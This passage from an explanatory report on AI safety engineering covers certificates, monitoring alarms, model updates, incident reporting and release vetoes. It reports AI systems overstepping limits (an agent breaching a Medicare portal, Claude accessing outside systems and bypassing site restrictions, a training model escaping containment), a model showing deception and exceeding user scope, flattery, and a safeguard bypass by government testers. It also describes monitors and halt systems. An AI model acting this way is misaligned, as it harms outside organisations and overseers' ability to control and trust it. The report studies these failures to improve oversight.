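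The other objection is that a certificate implies that experts agree on what counts as safe. They do not agree for neural networks at levels A and B, and the aviation committee sensibly left those levels out of the new standard, so certificates will cover only what the committee could agree on. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, was bolder. It proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. If the certifiers had no sound method, developers would get that protection without any real assurance that their models were safe.

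An independent assessment like METR's avoids this problem because it need not end in a pass or a fail. This is probably the better form for frontier models for now. But someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and without a pass mark that person can choose to quote only the favourable findings.

### How to read a certificate

Suppose the supplier of the hypothetical brain-bleed program shows the hospital a certificate. It states that version 4.1 meets the requirements for flagging suspected bleeds on adult head scans taken without contrast dye on two named makes of scanner. It also requires unflagged scans to keep their normal place in the queue. The certificate is dated March 2026 and valid for three years.

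The scope seems to fit, but the hospital should check what the issuer tested. If the issuer reviewed only the supplier's documents, the catch rate is still the supplier's own figure. The hospital should ask for the full assessment report, which usually lists exclusions and unresolved problems that don't fit on one page. It should also confirm that the issuer's accreditation covers medical software.

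The assessed version may already be out of date. If the supplier now installs version 4.3, the hospital needs written evidence that the issuer has assessed the changes or agreed in advance that changes of that kind need no new assessment. The supplier's assurance that the update was minor is not enough if it included retraining.

The conditions are easy to overlook and are the part of the certificate most likely to cause trouble. If the hospital has a third make of scanner, the certificate doesn't cover the scans from it. If radiologists routinely leave unflagged scans until the end of their shift, the hospital is breaking the condition about the queue, even though the software hasn't changed since the issuer assessed it.

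The issuer may suspend the certificate before its expiry date, after a failed yearly audit or a serious incident, and the supplier's copy will not show the suspension. The hospital should check the issuer's register before signing the contract, and have the supplier agree to report any suspension within days.

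## Watching, changing and stopping a system in service

A certificate covers one version of a system, but the equipment, patients, staff and software around it keep changing. Once the system is in use, someone has to notice when the evidence for its safety no longer applies, decide what to do, and find out what went wrong after a failure. Engineers do this for conventional systems too, but it matters more for learned components because tests before release show less about how they will behave.

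### What to monitor

Monitoring the inputs gives the earliest warnings. A hospital using the brain-bleed program can record the scanner, settings and patient's age for each scan, and compare the mix with that in the original test. This would reveal a new make of scanner on its first day of use. But a change in the inputs doesn't show whether the program reads the new scans accurately.

The hospital can also count the program's flags. At the rates used so far, the program flags about 2,200 scans a year, or six a day. A day with no flags would happen by chance slightly less than once a year, so it probably means something has broken. A smaller problem would stay hidden, because even if the catch rate fell from 99 to 95 percent, the monthly total of about 180 flags would drop by only three.

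Only confirmed outcomes measure the catch rate directly, but they take longer to arrive. The National Academies committee points out that a self-driving car can check its prediction of a pedestrian's path within a few seconds. A hospital has to wait for a radiologist's report. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have defaulted.

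A hospital that relies on the one-hour cap also has to monitor the cap, measuring the time until the radiologist files a report.

### Setting the alarm

With 1,000 bleeds a year, the hospital sees about 83 a month. Suppose it has bought a better model that catches 99 percent of them. If *q* is the share of bleeds the program misses, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of at least *k* misses in a month is:

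P(at least k) = 1 − Σ C(83, i) qⁱ (1 − q)⁸³⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

Here C(83, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bleeds from 83. The table shows what happens when the hospital sets its alarm at different numbers of misses.

| Alarm goes off at | False alarms while the catch rate is 99% | Chance of catching a fall to 95% in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more misses | 20% of months | 92% |
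| 3 or more | 5% of months | 79% |
| 4 or more | 1% of months | 60% |
| 5 or more | 0.2% of months | 40% |

An alarm set at four misses would go off falsely about once in eight and a half years. After a fall to 95 percent, it would have a 60 percent chance of going off within the first month and a 94 percent chance within three months. Each month of delay means about three extra missed bleeds. If 2 percent of those lead to harm, that is about 0.07 harmed patients a month, so the hospital can accept a fairly slow alarm. It might still prefer to set the alarm at three misses, because one false alarm every 20 months is tolerable if each takes an afternoon to investigate.

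Monthly counts are poor at detecting a slow decline. If the catch rate slipped to 97 percent, the alarm at four misses would have only a 24 percent chance of going off in the first month. The hospital can easily add a second alarm at 19 misses in any calendar year, which would detect that decline about 99 percent of the time and give a false alarm in fewer than 1 percent of years.

An unreliable model is harder to monitor because new misses are difficult to distinguish from its usual ones. If the hospital had kept its 95 percent model, it would have had to set the monthly alarm at ten misses to keep false alarms below 1 percent. That alarm would detect a fall to 90 percent in the first month only about a third of the time.

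### Confirming the misses

All these figures assume that someone eventually confirms every miss. If only half the misses are confirmed, the chance that the alarm at four detects a fall to 95 percent in the first month drops from 60 percent to 15 percent.

Some misses are likely to stay hidden. A radiologist who has come to trust the program may read an unflagged scan quickly and overlook the same small bleed that the program missed. The hospital would then have no record of the bleed, and the program would look more accurate than it is.

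The easiest check is to compare every radiologist's report with the program's flag automatically. The hospital can also look up patients who come back with a bleed within a few weeks and re-read their earlier scans. Asking a second radiologist to re-read a random sample is much less efficient. If the program catches 95 percent of bleeds, about four of the roughly 1,480 scans it leaves unflagged each month would show a bleed, so re-reading a tenth of the unflagged scans would find one missed bleed every two or three months.

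### Deciding when to switch it off

An alarm is of little use unless the hospital has decided in advance how to respond, as with an error budget. Switching the program off is safe, but it would end the faster care that a program at 95 percent still gives 950 patients a year. It is usually better to tell the radiologists, shorten the cap on waiting times if there are enough staff, and look for the cause.

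Some failures justify switching the program off immediately, such as when a timer has stopped or the program flags nothing. Any radiologist on duty should be able to do this without asking permission, since the worst result of a mistake is a slower queue for a few hours. Only someone more senior, such as the clinical safety officer, should be able to restart the program, and only after seeing evidence that the fault is gone.

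### Updating the model

Retraining can make a model better overall but worse for some patients. Suppose version 4.1 missed 20 of 600 test bleeds and version 4.3 misses 15. The new version may have fixed 15 of the old misses and added ten new ones, perhaps all of the same type. The hospital should therefore run both versions on the same scans and have a radiologist examine any scan where the versions disagree.

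The hospital can then run the new version silently for a few weeks, recording its flags without changing the queue. If the results are good, the hospital can switch over while keeping the old version ready to restore. It also has to update the hazard analysis and safety case, and check that its alarm thresholds still suit the new version.

Medical device regulation has the most developed rules for changing a machine learning system in service. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining the model often could. Since December 2022, federal law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

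Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, including the results a version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. A plan for the brain-bleed program might let the supplier retrain it on scans from new makes of scanner, as long as each version catches 95 percent of the bleeds in a fresh set of scans and does no worse on small ones. It could not cover a new purpose, such as finding blocked arteries. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment do not trigger another.

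These plans save a lot of time, and they make manufacturers decide what counts as an acceptable update before they have one to sell. Their main weakness is that the FDA approves the method without seeing each new version before hospitals get it. A badly written plan could also allow a gradual decline. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could lower the catch rate from 95 to 90 percent without violating the plan. It is safer to compare every version with the one the FDA originally cleared.

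### When the supplier changes the model

A company that builds on a general-purpose model has less control, because the model runs on the supplier's computers and the supplier can replace it. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which had the same product name. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from others had fallen from 84 to 51 percent, partly because the June version was less likely to work through the steps when asked.

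Suppliers can also misjudge their own updates. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed bad decisions. The company's standard evaluations and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery. About three days later it began restoring the previous version, which it could do quickly because it had kept it.

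Customers cannot restore a version that the supplier has withdrawn. They can ask for a contract that lets them stay on a specific dated version and requires notice before it is retired, early enough to test its replacement. They can also send the model a fixed set of test questions every day and investigate any change in the answers. For a general-purpose model this check is only partial, because the questions cover a small part of what the model does. If a supplier will not agree to any of these contract terms, the customer should not rely on the model for anything that could injure someone.

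### Investigating a missed bleed

Suppose the hospital's alarm goes off after a month with five misses, four of them from one of its three scanners. (These figures are invented.) That pattern could be due to chance. If the three scanners are equally busy, at least four of five misses will come from the same one about 14 percent of the time by chance alone.

The investigators should first preserve the scans, the program's version and scores, the queue logs and the staffing rota, because an update could overwrite some of them. If they then learn that an engineer changed the scanner's settings at the start of the month, they can test that explanation by reprocessing the four scans to match the old settings and running them through the same version of the program. If the program now flags them, the settings are very probably the cause. The investigators can do the same with every unflagged scan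 from that scanner since the change, to find other patients whose bleeds went unnoticed.

Nobody may ever be able to explain in detail why the network missed those bleeds, but the hospital doesn't need that explanation to prevent more misses. It does need to know why the engineer didn't tell the radiology department about the new settings, and whether the cap on waiting times worked for all five patients. "The program made an error" and "the operator made an error" are both poor findings because the hospital already knew that such errors would happen. A better finding would lead to a rule, such as running a set of test scans after every change to a scanner.

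### How aviation investigates

A hospital that investigates its own mistakes has some reason to be lenient. Aviation deals with this problem by separating accident investigators from the people who run and regulate flights.

In the United States, an airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident and after certain serious incidents. The NTSB can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders to find the probable cause, and it then recommends changes. It can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, so the NTSB can criticise that work as an outsider. In September 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB recommended that the FAA change how it checks manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots will react.

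Pilots, mechanics and controllers can also report problems confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The FAA does not use these reports to punish people, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person files a report within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. The system therefore collects many accounts of near misses that people are not required to report and that few would volunteer if they expected a fine.

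AI has no equivalent of the NTSB or of NASA's reporting system. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. This is closer to whistleblower protection than to a routine way of reporting small mistakes. Volunteers maintain a public AI Incident Database, but it relies heavily on news stories, which usually lack the logs an investigator would need.

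### Reporting deadlines

Laws on AI do now require some notification. The table compares their deadlines with those in aviation.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation rules | Accidents and certain serious incidents | Immediately |
| EU aviation rules | Listed safety occurrences | 72 hours for the employee to report, then 72 hours for the organisation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
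| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice for those models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, including 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents at frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU's deadlines for high-risk systems will have little effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules begin to apply. Reports of injuries involving the brain-bleed program will mostly stay under medical device law. The duty for general-purpose models already applies.

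SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a government website without hurting anyone would probably not count.

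Companies may also have their own definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties and uses the laws' thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Staff who handle incidents therefore have to check more than one definition, ideally before an incident happens.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as an impact on the side of the car and followed its normal procedure of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

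Pulling over is a sensible response to most minor crashes, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car. Engineers could have found this case beforehand by analysing when pulling over would be unsafe, as part of a hazard analysis.

Cruise told regulators about the crash promptly. At meetings the next day, its staff tried to show a video that included the dragging, but they had trouble with the internet connection and did not mention the dragging aloud. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The company's written reports to the federal road safety regulator also left it out. The law firm attributed the omissions to poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees intended to deceive them.

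California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. A year after the suspension, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

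A short deadline did not help in the Cruise case, because the report filed on time was incomplete. Regulators needed the car's full recording, which an aviation investigator would have collected routinely. Cruise's silence about the crash probably damaged the company more than the crash alone would have, which gives other companies a strong reason to be open.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese,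 said nobody believed it had accessed personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. It told the government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public inbox for reporting security flaws. Staff first saw the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

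In *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, Kobie (2026) reported Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay. The complaint was fair about the 29 days, which would have exceeded even the longest deadline in the table if one had applied. Better monitoring would have shortened the first 54 days, but a reporting deadline would not have, because it starts only when the company knows about the incident.

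The government also lost time. An airline reporting an accident calls a duty officer whose job is to take such calls. Developers and governments could agree on a similar contact for AI incidents at almost no cost, without waiting for the AI safety law that Australia plans for 2027.

### Anthropic's searches of its own records

Anthropic also failed to notice some incidents when they happened. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems three times during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were connected to the internet by mistake. An outside partner had built the tests, so this was another failure at the boundary between two organisations.

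Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found a fourth incident. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a further set. Staff came across that set in August while collecting records for METR, the outside evaluator, and found the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

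That result is reassuring, but it rests on only four incidents. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic could test the search better by planting a few hundred artificial incidents in the records and counting how many the search found. The discovery of the fourth case also shows that preparing for outside review makes a company look through its own files, a benefit that depends little on the reviewer's judgement.

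In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on websites and in its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and called the real-world impact minimal. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

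Anthropic published these cases even though they had caused little harm, which is roughly the kind of disclosure aviation encourages through confidential reporting. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. This is reasonable, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's account of how minor the incidents were. An independent investigator could have examined the details without publishing them.

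### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company introduced. As the model produces each piece of text, detectors check its internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

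On 20 September, a model in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached the public internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the people backing it up took another two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. If the alert was in the most serious class, the run should have stopped about two hours earlier under the 30-minute rule.

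OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The first assumption was wrong, but the second held. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. The pause ended on 1 October.

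This was a serious response, and a safety case helped guide it by letting OpenAI identify which assumption had failed. But OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided for itself when it had met them. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before US airlines could fly the plane again, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

OpenAI now has a central system for stopping jobs across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the models' output stops, much as trains stop when a railway signal breaks. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company also stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

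The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. In September, detection took up to 15 minutes, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. The halt system is simple enough to test thoroughly. About 3,000 trial halts without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, provided the trials resemble a real emergency and test the alarm as well as the switch.

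## Deciding whether to appoint specialists and what authority to give them

Testing, monitoring and halting a model require people with the time and authority to do them. An organisation can hire specialists, as aviation and the railways do, or add the work to the duties of its existing engineers and managers. The case for specialists is strong where a mistake could injure people and weak for most other uses. Appointing them also achieves little if the rest of the organisation is free to ignore them.

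### The argument for specialists

The argument for appointing a specialist has three premises. Safety is a property of the whole system, so someone must be responsible for the whole. People are bad at checking their own work, so that person should not be the builder. The methods take years to learn, so the job should go to someone who specializes in them.

The crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a useful test of all three. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a self-driving division with more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations had that duty alongside others, and had no experience in safety management.

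Uber's car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its software did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and another part of the company had trained them to watch for this hazard.

Uber had also removed several safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, whose radar interfered with Uber's. Uber's software did not brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the driver to act. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining driver was streaming a television show on her phone. Supervisors rarely watched the driver-facing camera footage, although occasional checks over the previous year had caught 18 drivers breaking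 the phone policy.

This is good evidence that someone has to be responsible for the whole system. An engineer working on the brakes could assume that the driver was attentive, while a manager planning shifts could assume that the car would brake, and it was nobody's job to notice that each safeguard depended on the other.

The crash also supports separating the checker from the builder, though less directly. The person who had to assess the risk of using a smaller crew also ran the operation that benefited from the smaller crew. Boeing's representatives faced the same kind of conflict on the 737 MAX.

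Uber then created a separate safety department under an experienced manager, hired an aviation safety specialist, and let any employee request a halt to testing. Even with these people, it expected to need four to five years to set up a full safety management system, which suggests that the methods take years to learn and put into practice.

The National Academies committee claims more broadly, in its Finding 4-1, that putting machine learning safely into physical systems requires a new engineering discipline, in which machine learning researchers take a wider view of the system and safety engineers learn what is distinctive about machine learning. The committee also lists ten gaps in the research. This supports the view that the work needs specialist knowledge, but it also means an organisation hiring today will find few people who have all of it. The organisation will probably have to pair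 a safety engineer with a machine learning engineer and let them teach each other.

One crash is not enough to establish that a safety department would have prevented it. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber's later record would not establish it either, because the company also restored the second crew member and the Volvo's braking, changed the software, and limited testing to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop. In Uber's own simulation, the new software alone avoided the crash. But someone would have had to ask for that software before the crash, and Uber had no one whose main job was to do so.

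### Achiam and Byrnes on general AI

Some researchers doubt that established safety engineering can do much for the most capable AI. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, disagreed, and in 2021 he called rejecting other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" ever made by otherwise very smart people. In 2022 he urged researchers to write a specification, hundreds of pages long, of the required behaviour and acceptable error for each area of use.

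Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies to him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes used to work as a physicist at an engineering company, where he saw how colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a probe that flew into the Sun's corona. The engineers knew exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions, and they had models that predicted its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They tested it to collect measurements as well as to see whether it passed, because a mismatch with the model would reveal something they had overlooked. The sensor package worked the first time it reached the corona, although nobody could have tested it there beforehand.

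Byrnes argues that nobody can specify in advance what an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. By AGI he means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him a specification for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AI that could build such a business would be valuable because nobody would have to specify what it should do.

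But Byrnes still considers the older practices necessary. AGI with a chance to entrench its own power would have to behave well the first time, as the solar probe did. He calls them "the bare minimum" for making such a task very difficult instead of hopeless. He says he doesn't know what the equivalent for AGI would look like, but guesses that the specification would cover the AI's motives more than its actions.

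A long list of what an AI must not do may not make it obey, but testers can use the list to decide what to test, and staff can use it to decide when to stop a system. Byrnes therefore seems too quick to reject the obvious objection to his argument, that engineers only need to specify these prohibitions. He replies that an AI that follows the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is, and that if the AI follows the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would do as well as 300 pages.

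One reader pointed out that AI companies already write very long specifications for today's chatbots. Another suggested aiming for 99.99 percent reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes compared that to a car that is 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but has never been driven in cold rain. He worries about distribution shift because developers cannot safely test an AI in the world it might create.

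The two men disagree largely because they have different systems in mind. The brain-bleed program has a narrow task, a known setting and a correct answer for every scan, so Byrnes's argument is no reason for a hospital to do without a safety engineer. At a frontier developer, his argument means that a safety engineer can't yet certify the most capable models but can still identify what is missing.

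*We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no amount of engineering rigour would currently make superintelligence safe to build. It notes that NASA accepts at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing a rocket's crew, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. If that argument is right, a specialist could help most by refusing approval. Specialists without the power to refuse might even do harm by making development look safer than it is.

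### Will everyone else stop caring?

A safety department can give other people an excuse to stop thinking about safety. A programmer who would once have worried about a risky feature may assume that the department will catch it. The danger is greater when the department is small. According to *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, even smaller companies have only about one to one and a half security staff per hundred employees. Other employees make most of the decisions that affect security, and the same would be true of safety.

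Having no safety department also causes problems. On the Atlas missile projects, everyone was responsible for safety, but no one was employed specifically to work on it. It is better for each product's manager to remain accountable for its safety while the specialist supplies the methods and challenges the results. The essay quotes a similar principle from cloud computing, where a customer can delegate the work of managing a risk but not the accountability for it. Managers can also check who adds entries to the hazard log. If every entry comes from the safety department, everyone else has probably stopped looking for hazards.

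### Does the title promise too much?

Nobody can calculate whether a large neural network will fail in the way an engineer can for a bridge, so the title "safety engineer" may lead people to expect too much. The National Academies committee considers the evaluation of whole machine learning systems in their real settings "largely a green field". Some people responsible for AI risk are not engineers. In a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals, cited in the cybersecurity practitioner's essay, about half of those working on AI governance were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments.

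This justifies being careful with the job title more than it justifies leaving the work undone. A specialist who reports that the evidence does not support a release is doing the job properly. The organisation should state in writing what the specialist's signature means, such as "I have checked that the hazard analysis covers this version", so that nobody takes it as a guarantee.

### Are most uses too minor?

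Most uses of machine learning can't seriously hurt anyone, so appointing a safety engineer for each one would waste a lot of money. According to the essay, US banking guidance scaled the checking of a model to how much the bank relied on it, but always called for some. That seems right if the minimum can be as little as an afternoon's work. For example, a bakery that drafts its menus with a chatbot needs someone to check the allergen information, but not a safety engineer.

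The essay also argues that nine safety-critical industries all put safety expertise in the organisations that operate a technology as well as in those that build it. The author credits Claude with helping to extend the comparison beyond cybersecurity. The pattern is believable, but these industries are on the list because they are dangerous, so they are a good guide for hospitals and airlines but a poor one for an ordinary office deciding whether it needs a specialist.

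### Could AI do the work?

AI can already do some safety research better than people. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed methods for reducing ten known alignment failures, and that the best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. But each failure had a benchmark, so the agents could measure each attempt and try again. Much of a safety engineer's work, such as judging whether a staffing assumption will hold next winter, has no such score.

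*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this less measurable kind of judgement. Experienced researchers scored AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. The test used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and had given clearly different scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60 percent of these pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher.

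Sixty percent is a weak result. A model that guessed would have about a 4 percent chance of getting at least 55 of the 92 pairs right, so the best of a dozen such models would reach that score more than a third of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best models on general agent tests, scored near chance.

The benchmark has limits. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. One reader of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that the models had too little opportunity to think or search the web. The human judgements were also unreliable, since the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before the discussions. That disagreement is a reason for an organisation to have specialists argue with each other before they decide a difficult safety question,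 rather than rely on a single expert's opinion.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with papers that human researchers later published. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A safety case with the same pattern would be well written but wrong, and a tired reviewer is most likely to approve that kind.

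Models may well improve at this, but a model that reviews a system built on the same or a similar model may still share its blind spots. For now, AI is more likely to reduce the number of specialists an organisation needs than to replace them all. It can draft worksheets, search logs and suggest hazards, while a person decides which suggestions to believe.

### Posts that already exist

Site reliability engineers for machine learning keep training jobs and live models running. They respond to outages, watch for late or corrupted data, and restore the previous version when a release goes wrong. Much of this work is ordinary engineering. In 2020, Daniel Papasian and Todd Underwood reviewed 96 failures of a large machine learning pipeline at Google and found that 60 had causes not directly related to machine learning. These engineers can often block new releases once a service has used up its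 error budget. But they mostly measure outages and delays, so they can miss a model that promptly returns wrong answers.

System safety engineers at self-driving companies do work closer to that of safety engineers in aviation. They analyse hazards, write requirements under standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and maintain the safety case. Safety managers have a different job, which the NTSB describes as giving safety briefings, assessing the risks of operations and maintaining the safety culture. In 2018, Uber could have benefited from a system safety engineer to find the gap in its software and a safety manager to notice that drivers were watching television, since someone good at one job would not necessarily have caught both problems.

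Frontier developers have more senior posts with less settled duties. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its capability evaluations, threat models and safeguards, at a salary of $555,000 plus equity. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, general counsel and chief information security officer can each propose changes to the framework the company uses to meet its legal duties. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy gave a "responsible scaling officer" a part in approving models for release, alongside the chief executive. The officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he had plenty of standing in the company but little independence from the research he had to judge.

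Organisations that use AI but don't build it more often appoint a chief AI officer. The cybersecurity practitioner's essay cites an IBM survey in which about 26 percent of companies had one, up from 11 percent two years earlier. That officer's job is usually to get the company to use more AI, so someone else should decide whether a particular use is safe.

### Who can hold back a release?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had described the model as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala,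 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done.

This shows that safety tests can stop a commercially attractive release, but not that the head of safety systems can. Jain explained the decision in public, but a chief executive who had made it alone might also have asked her to explain it. OpenAI also lost fairly little by the decision, because it still had the previous model on sale and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A harder test would be a model with no replacement in sight when a competitor is about to launch.

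On paper, several people at OpenAI can stop a model's training or release. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision. Peters reported for The Verge in September 2024 that a board committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The September 2026 guidelines also let any one of several senior leaders veto a training run.

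Giving several people a veto makes it more likely that someone will stop a dangerous run, but also that someone will block a safe one. As an invented example, suppose five leaders each miss half of the dangerous runs and wrongly block 5 percent of the safe ones. If they judged independently, as a group they would miss about 3 percent of the dangerous runs (0.5⁵) but block 23 percent of the safe ones (1 − 0.95⁵). Leaders who work for the same company and read the same safety case are likely to overlook the same problems, so the share of dangerous runs they all miss could be much closer to half. Giving a veto to an outsider with different information might therefore help more than giving one to a fifth insider.

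Outsiders have less power. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found a way around its safeguards on cyber requests with only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and went ahead with the release, although the institute could not properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Governments can intervene more forcefully. In 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic withdraw access to its most advanced models, though this was a rare step rather than a routine check.

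An internal veto also depends on who holds it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, had recently left OpenAI, as had Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who used to lead safety teams there. These departures show that authority based on one person's reputation can disappear within a few months, so the company should write the powers into the job description. They don't show that anyone overruled the three.

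### A procedure for deciding

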